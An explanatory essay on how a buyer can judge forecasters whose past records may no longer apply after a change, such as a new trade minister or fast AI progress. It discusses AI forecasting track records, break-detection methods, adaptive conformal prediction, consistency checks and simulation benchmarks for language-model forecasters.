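This affects how far the tournament should lower the buyer's opinion of superforecasters compared with experts. If the four AI questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' forecasts and about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters', so the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If one underlying error settled all four, they would provide about as much evidence as a single question, and each question alone favours the experts by only 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. The right ratio is probably closer to these lower figures. In the survey about 2025, by contrast, the median was too high on one test, too low on two and almost exact on two more, so a single shared error can't explain all the results.

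Finally, people may have picked out the misses afterwards. If so, a list chosen in another way should show errors in both directions, or even the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, grades what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed because AI developed more slowly than predicted, including one that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Todd names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the few people who foresaw the mathematical results. With so many public predictions, though, somebody was likely to be right, as with the stockbroker's 625 readers.

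Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. Collective forecasts do well elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were consistently biased in some highly consequential areas.

Selection can't explain the errors in the 2022 tournament, because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, and both groups underestimated all four AI results. The website's list also covers different people, as it is mostly bold claims by company leaders and famous scientists. Todd suggests reading "in six months" from a company leader as "in six to 18 months". A leader whose predictions consistently come true a year late fails every test with a deadline but may still be more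 useful than someone who expects the same result in 2054.

The buyer should therefore give a superforecaster's general record less weight for questions about AI capabilities than for questions about elections. Using the wrong reference class best explains the errors of 2022, and faster AI progress probably contributed to errors after 2024. She has much less reason to discount superforecasters' predictions about export bans, where the past cases they use may be good comparisons.

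### Whether a record on AI carries over to politics

The people who did foresee rapid progress now have impressive records, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, warns against relying on them too heavily. "Alpha" is investors' word for an advantage over the market. Nardo argues that these forecasters gained theirs largely by taking trend lines seriously even when the implications sounded like science fiction. The future of AI now depends more on politics, international relations, the economy and culture, where trend lines help less. For example, nobody can predict from a graph of test scores whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

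The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Nardo credits it with five successes:

- Text predictors became chatbots, then models that reason in writing, then agents.
- By 2023, AI earned enough revenue to pay for training runs costing over $100 million.
- The scenario was right about the size of the largest training run in 2024.
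- AI assistants became common in 2026.
- Chatbots talked about their feelings, and companies shaped what they said.

The failed predictions were mostly political or cultural. Kokotajlo expected a large surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, censorship and personalised feeds that sorted people into bubbles, and AI that changed people's political views. He now says his propaganda prediction was basically a miss and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

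Nardo's division between technical successes and political failures isn't clean, because revenue is an economic matter and what companies let chatbots say about their feelings is at least partly a cultural one. The four failures may also all come from Kokotajlo overestimating how persuasive AI would be. More persuasive AI would have made all four developments more likely, so they shouldn't count as four separate tests of his political judgment.

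*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with several colleagues in 2025, provides a second test. Nardo considers its technical forecasts roughly on track but notes that it predicted China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

Two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed a year away takes 16 months. The technical forecasts weren't all more accurate than the economic ones. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading AI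 company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. A company valuation of $500 billion came in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

Even a technical forecast's success can depend on which version people grade. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the scenario's underlying model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the team's published curve, which contained an error.

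The economic forecasts got worse with time. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed shows a similar difference. Its respondents were fairly close on most test scores, but revenue was almost twice their median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the median forecast for it. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on these effects to extrapolate from. The survey supports Nardo's view of where the advantage lies, with evidence from 421 people rather than one small group of friends and colleagues.

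Forecasters' success on employment and national income is only a partial counterexample. They were right that little would change, but anyone who assumed no change would have been right too. A client would learn more from a correct forecast of a large economic shift, and neither scenario has yet provided one.

Nardo also takes the growing vagueness of AI forecasts as a sign that the advantage is fading. *What 2026 Looks Like* described a single future five years away, while *AI 2027* gave wide ranges of dates despite having more people, more modelling and a shorter horizon. It also largely takes political responses as given. But a single detailed story isn't a probability forecast, and a wide range can reflect what someone knows more accurately. If the wider ranges prove well calibrated, they would be an improvement, though less useful to a client who wants to plan around one date.

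Superforecasters are still not the automatic choice for questions about AI politics. Their records cover diplomacy and elections, but a forecast about negotiations over AI also depends on what AI can do by then, and many of them have underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster says AI capabilities grow faster than people put them to use. He expects self-driving cars, for example, to spread slowly because each new city brings more regulation.

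The buyer's contract depends on both speeds. People who extrapolate AI trends are probably the better judges of how well a model will forecast export bans in two years. But their record is much weaker evidence about whether her firm's lenders will accept a model's figure in place of the consultant's, or whether the exporting country will still let foreign AI companies collect its market data.

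## Checks to use when the old record may not apply

Suppose a new minister takes over the exporting country's trade ministry. The rice buyer's consultant has a good record, but all of it dates from earlier ministers. The buyer can give more weight to new outcomes as they arrive. Before any arrive, she can look for faults in the forecasts or find out how the consultant coped with earlier changes. All of these checks can miss a real break, and some often raise false alarms.

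### Shorter windows and tests for a break

With a *rolling window*, the buyer scores only the most recent questions and drops the oldest whenever a new one settles. When the price signal that forecaster B relied on became worthless, B's lifetime average took 400 more questions to fall to the level of A's. With a window of 50 questions, B's average would be expected to fall that far after 25 new questions, and with a window of 20, after 10.

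Shorter windows produce more false alarms. While the price signal still works, B's true lead is 0.06, but luck puts A ahead in about 10% of 20-question windows and 2% of 50-question windows. If the buyer checked at the end of each full window for 400 questions, her chance of at least one false alarm would be nearly 90% with 20-question windows and about one in six with 50-question windows.

*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) explains that standard tests for a break aren't designed for repeated use and can't detect a break in the most recent data. Its method instead keeps a running total of a model's forecast errors, each divided by its usual size. While the model is right, the errors tend to cancel out. After a break, the total may drift, and the forecaster raises an alarm if it crosses a boundary. The boundary widens over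 time, so the chance of a false alarm stays limited however long the monitoring lasts. The method assumes that the first part of the record contains no break, because the forecaster uses that part to measure the usual size of an error.

The buyer should keep a running total of B's Brier score minus A's on each question. On average, that total falls by 0.06 a question before the price signal fails and rises by 0.06 a question afterwards. A running total of B's forecast errors would not reveal the change, because the errors cancel exactly. After the signal fails, B's 10% forecasts are 20 points too low and B's 60% forecasts are 30 points too high, but B makes 60 of the first kind for every 40 of the second.

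After an alarm, Eklund and colleagues wait five periods, then combine a model fitted to the whole record with one fitted only to data since the alarm. They give the newer model more weight each period until they use it alone. They compared this with other methods on simulated data. The table gives each method's typical error divided by that of a model fitted to the whole record, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

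| Method | No break | Largest break |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 periods | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| Window of 60 periods | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| Average over all window lengths | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Heavy weight on the latest data | 1.26 | 0.41 |
| Monitoring, then combining two models | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Monitoring was safe but helped little, because small breaks are hard to detect and alarms come late. On 94 British economic series, monitoring reduced the error in 1992–99 by about 2% on average, while averaging over window lengths reduced it by 8%. On 97 American series, which had far fewer breaks, averaging increased the error in 1975–86 by 3%. Eklund and colleagues found no method that was always best, but considered averaging a good compromise.

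They tested forecasting models, not advisers, but the buyer can average scores over several periods in the same way. Twenty-five questions after the price signal fails, B would typically be 0.06 behind A over the last 20 questions, level over the last 50, 0.03 ahead over the last 100 and 0.053 ahead over all 425. B's average lead across the four periods is only 0.006. The buyer should stop counting on B's old advantage, though she doesn't yet have good grounds to prefer A.

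### Ranges that widen after misses

The buyer may also want a forecast of a quantity, such as the price of rice in three months, with a range around it. *Conformal prediction* uses the sizes of past errors to set a range that should contain the outcome a chosen share of the time, say 90%. It assumes past and future errors are interchangeable, which may not be true under a new minister.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this assumption by adjusting the range after every outcome. Let α be the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, here 10%, and let αₜ be the share that the method allows for on question t. The update rule is

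αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the size of the steps. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range. A hit raises it slightly, which narrows the range.

Suppose γ is 0.05 and past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 a tonne.

| Question | αₜ | Range around the forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
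| 1 | 10% | ±$33 | inside |
| 2 | 10.5% | ±$32 | outside |
| 3 | 6% | ±$38 | outside |
| 4 | 1.5% | ±$49 | inside |
| 5 | 2% | ±$47 | inside |

Two misses widen the range by about half. Another miss on question 4 would have pushed αₜ below zero and made the range infinite. With the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, αₜ would take 23 misses in a row to fall from 10% to below zero. A larger γ makes the range adjust faster to a break, but it also makes the range swing widely after misses that were only bad luck.

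Whatever process produces the outcomes, the share of misses after T questions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With the buyer's figures, this is 19/T. She would need 190 outcomes, or almost 16 years at one a month, to guarantee a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target. The rule suits markets that produce an outcome every day. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the daily price swings of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ranges set without the adjustment failed during the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive ranges covered close to 90% of outcomes, averaged over two years.

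A forecaster can get coverage right, as with calibration, without knowing anything about the process. For example, a range that is infinite nine times out of ten and empty the tenth covers 90% of outcomes. Adaptive ranges can protect the buyer from a consultant's overconfidence, but they aren't evidence that the consultant understands the new minister.

All these methods also work badly when outcomes arrive late. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) warn in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* that delayed outcomes may describe a regime that has already ended. They therefore make cautious corrections and look for changes in the evidence available before each forecast. For example, the buyer could check whether prices now jump more often than they used to. But if prices jump as often as before and the new minister ignores the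 jumps, the buyer can detect the change only from outcomes.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some mistakes are visible before anything happens. Suppose the language model gives a 50% chance of a drought by October, an 80% chance of an export ban if there is a drought, and a 25% chance of both. The first two figures imply a 40% chance of both, so the three can't all be right. Someone who could bet against the model at these odds would be certain to make money:

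| Bet | Drought and ban | Drought, no ban | No drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $25 to receive $100 if both happen | +$75 | −$25 | −$25 |
| Take $80 and pay $100 if a ban follows a drought (refund if no drought) | −$20 | +$80 | $0 |
| Take $40 and pay $80 if there is a drought | −$40 | −$40 | +$40 |
| Total | +$15 | +$15 | +$15 |

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated ten checks of this kind and measured each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. A model failed a check if it was at least as inconsistent as someone who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite and 56% of those that reworded the same question. Because o1-mini dates from 2024, current models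 may do much better.

Paleka and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, inconsistency on the drought type of check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The check on opposites was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. They caution that they tested few models, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

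Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy certain checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but not reliably on others. An adviser that always says 50% passes several of the ten checks, although it would fail the drought check because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Consistent forecasts can also be wrong, because consistency only requires the probabilities to agree with each other. B expects prices to jump in 40% of cases, and restrictions to follow in 60% of those cases and 10% of the rest. That implies an overall restriction rate of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%, which is what B would say if asked. When the price signal fails, these figures are still consistent, but two of them are badly wrong.

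The check is more likely to help when an adviser has only partly adjusted to a change. Suppose the consultant hears about the new minister and lowers the overall chance of a ban to 15%, but still puts the chance of a price jump at 40% and the chance of a ban after a jump at 60%. Those last two figures imply at least a 24% chance of a ban. The buyer doesn't know which figure is wrong, but she has a good reason to ask the consultant.

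### Predicting another team's answer

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests scoring forecasters against one another when a question won't be settled in time. The organiser splits people with good records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If they all expect the other team to study the evidence carefully and reach the same conclusion they would, they have an incentive to study it carefully too.

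The method can fail if forecasters don't expect careful answers from each other. If everyone expected everyone else to answer zero, answering zero would win the prize. Karger and colleagues show that careful work is the only stable strategy if the prize is large enough, at least one forecaster is known to work hard, and all believe that hard work leads to the same answer. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on answers in advance, so the organiser has to keep the members anonymous.

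In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both groups beat the control group. On a measure that scored the whole range of each forecast, those paid for accuracy did slightly better than those paid for matching the panel (p = 0.03). The questions resolved within weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for 2080.

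In a second study, in summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast of total deaths for 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and 317,000 had died by the end of September. These errors were in the total deaths, so they don't prove that the policy ranking was wrong, but they do show that careful forecasters working under this incentive can make large errors in the same direction.

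A regime change makes such errors more likely. Suppose one forecaster has learned that the new minister opposes bans and puts the chance of a ban at 20%. If she expects the other team to say 70% because of the ministry's past behaviour, she will earn more by saying 70% too. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large team somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, there is about a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But one well-informed person on the other team won't move its median much unless they convince their teammates.

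In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios, where there may be no better way to reward effort. It can fail there if good forecasters all start from the same wrong reference class, as most seem to have done with AI in 2022.

### Testing a record across a change

To learn about a break, the buyer can leave out a whole period, fit any corrections to the rest of the record, and score the forecasts for the period she left out. This tells her more than splitting the record into random halves, because both halves cover the same periods. For example, a correction for the bias in the Bank of England's 2015–19 wage forecasts might have looked excellent on a random half of those years, but it would have made the forecasts for 2022–25 worse.

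Suppose the trade ministry has changed hands four times in twenty years. The buyer could score the consultant separately on the first year after each change. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the next minister may not resemble any of the earlier ones, but the forecasts from those four years are more relevant to her problem than hundreds from settled periods. She can't test the language model this way, because it may have learned the outcomes in training.

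Leaving out whole topics works the same way. A good average across many topics doesn't guarantee a good score on the next one, as the study EconoTimes reported illustrates.

The buyer can also ask for *conditional forecasts* about a change before it happens. In March, she might ask for the chance of a ban by October if a new minister takes office by June. She can score the answer only if a new minister does take office by then. If one such condition in five comes true, she needs 250 forecasts to get 50 scores. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

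A conditional forecast also doesn't show what the condition would cause. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives but still predicts more deaths if a government imposes one, because governments are more likely to do so in a severe outbreak. They suggest asking what would happen if the policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same. That is a better question, but nobody can observe the same country both with and without the policy.

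### Replaying a strategy game

In a computer game, researchers can load the same saved position twice, change one thing in one copy, and compare what happens in each. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains that such games contain both real trends and sudden shocks, so a model can do badly if it gives too much weight to a trend continuing.

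*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) described in June an early version of a test in which models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast later events. The researchers changed one civilisation's government to a republic in some runs and gave it 500 gold in others. To check whether conditional wording alone affected the answers, they also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was almost the same with that condition (0.165) as without it (0.169).

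*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models. The researchers ran eight Freeciv games to turn 60, then ran the rest of each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 300 of the 1,000 runs, its true chance is about 30%. A forecast of 50% then has a squared error of 0.04, and the score no longer depends on luck in a single outcome.

The researchers then told the models one fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked for new forecasts. Where the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Their average squared error was 0.119, about the same as if they had kept their first forecasts. A rule that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in the other games had an error of 0.064, and no model did better.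 If real forecasts work similarly, the language model may be right that a new minister makes a ban less likely and still give the buyer an inaccurate probability.

The models did better in a disease simulator, where they forecast infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models in that comparison beat a simple rule that ignored the vaccine. But the report they were given described how the disease spreads, and the buyer has no such description of the new minister.

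Replays also provide enough rare events to score forecasts, which real records seldom do. In a simulated city, researchers asked models 940 questions about events with an average chance of 1.5%. Every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%.

It is uncertain how much of this applies outside games. Alexander thinks the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between models' scores in their simulations and on Metaculus's FutureEval. But more capable models tend to do well on both, and after adjusting for general capability, Lee and colleagues could not rule out that no link remained. They also found that models underestimated the chance of high outcomes in both Freeciv and real-world forecasts. When models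 gave a 25% chance that an outcome would exceed a certain level in long-range Freeciv forecasts, it did so about 56% of the time. Forecasts of past measles cases in the United States showed the same error.

Lee and colleagues acknowledged in June that skill at Freeciv may not transfer to situations where people adapt, because the game has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow set routines. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test based on the game, states that good scores do not validate policy advice for human societies.

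### A procedure for one adviser

Suppose the consultant again says 70% a few weeks after the new minister takes office. The buyer first defines the class of questions she needs answered, such as whether this ministry will restrict exports of a given crop within three months. That class is wide enough to give her several outcomes a year, but it excludes the consultant's successes on harvests and elections. She also writes down what she thinks has changed. If only the decision-maker has changed, the consultant's drought forecasts may be as good as before. A client of the AI forecasters that Nardo describes would similarly score their political and technology forecasts separately.

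She then compares the old record with a baseline. Suppose the ministry has restricted exports in 30% of such cases, and the consultant's Brier score was 0.15, compared with 0.21 for forecasting 30% every time. The consultant had skill under the earlier ministers. If the score had been no better than 0.21, she could use the 30% and wouldn't need to ask whether the consultant's skill still applied.

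Next she discounts the old record. For simplicity, she considers only two possibilities. Either restrictions still follow 70% of the consultant's 70% forecasts, or those forecasts are now unrelated to events and restrictions follow them only at the baseline rate of 30%. If the consultant did well after two of the four earlier changes of minister, she might think the two possibilities equally likely. Her own forecast is then 50%, the average of 70% and 30%.

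She also starts a new record by asking the consultant about several other crops. Each time a restriction follows a 70% forecast, she multiplies the odds that the old record still applies by 7/3. Each time none follows, she multiplies them by 3/7. After five such forecasts, she would have:

| Restrictions out of five | Chance that the old record applies | Her forecast when the consultant says 70% |
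|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | 93% | 67% |

A $20,000 contract against a $50,000 loss is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 40%, so she would buy it only after two or more restrictions.

Five outcomes can reveal a complete failure but not a modest decline. According to Wilson, even a whole season of FutureEval couldn't show whether the professionals or the bots were better. If one drought affects all five crops, she should move her odds much less than the table suggests. She can learn more from these outcomes by asking the language model the same questions, because the cases where the two advisers disagree help her choose between them.

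Until the outcomes of the new questions are known, she should limit how much depends on the consultant. A three-month supply contract may cost more per tonne than a one-year contract, but it lets her decide again with better evidence. She should also write down in advance which results would restore her trust and which would make her return to the 30% baseline, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why a particular miss shouldn't count.
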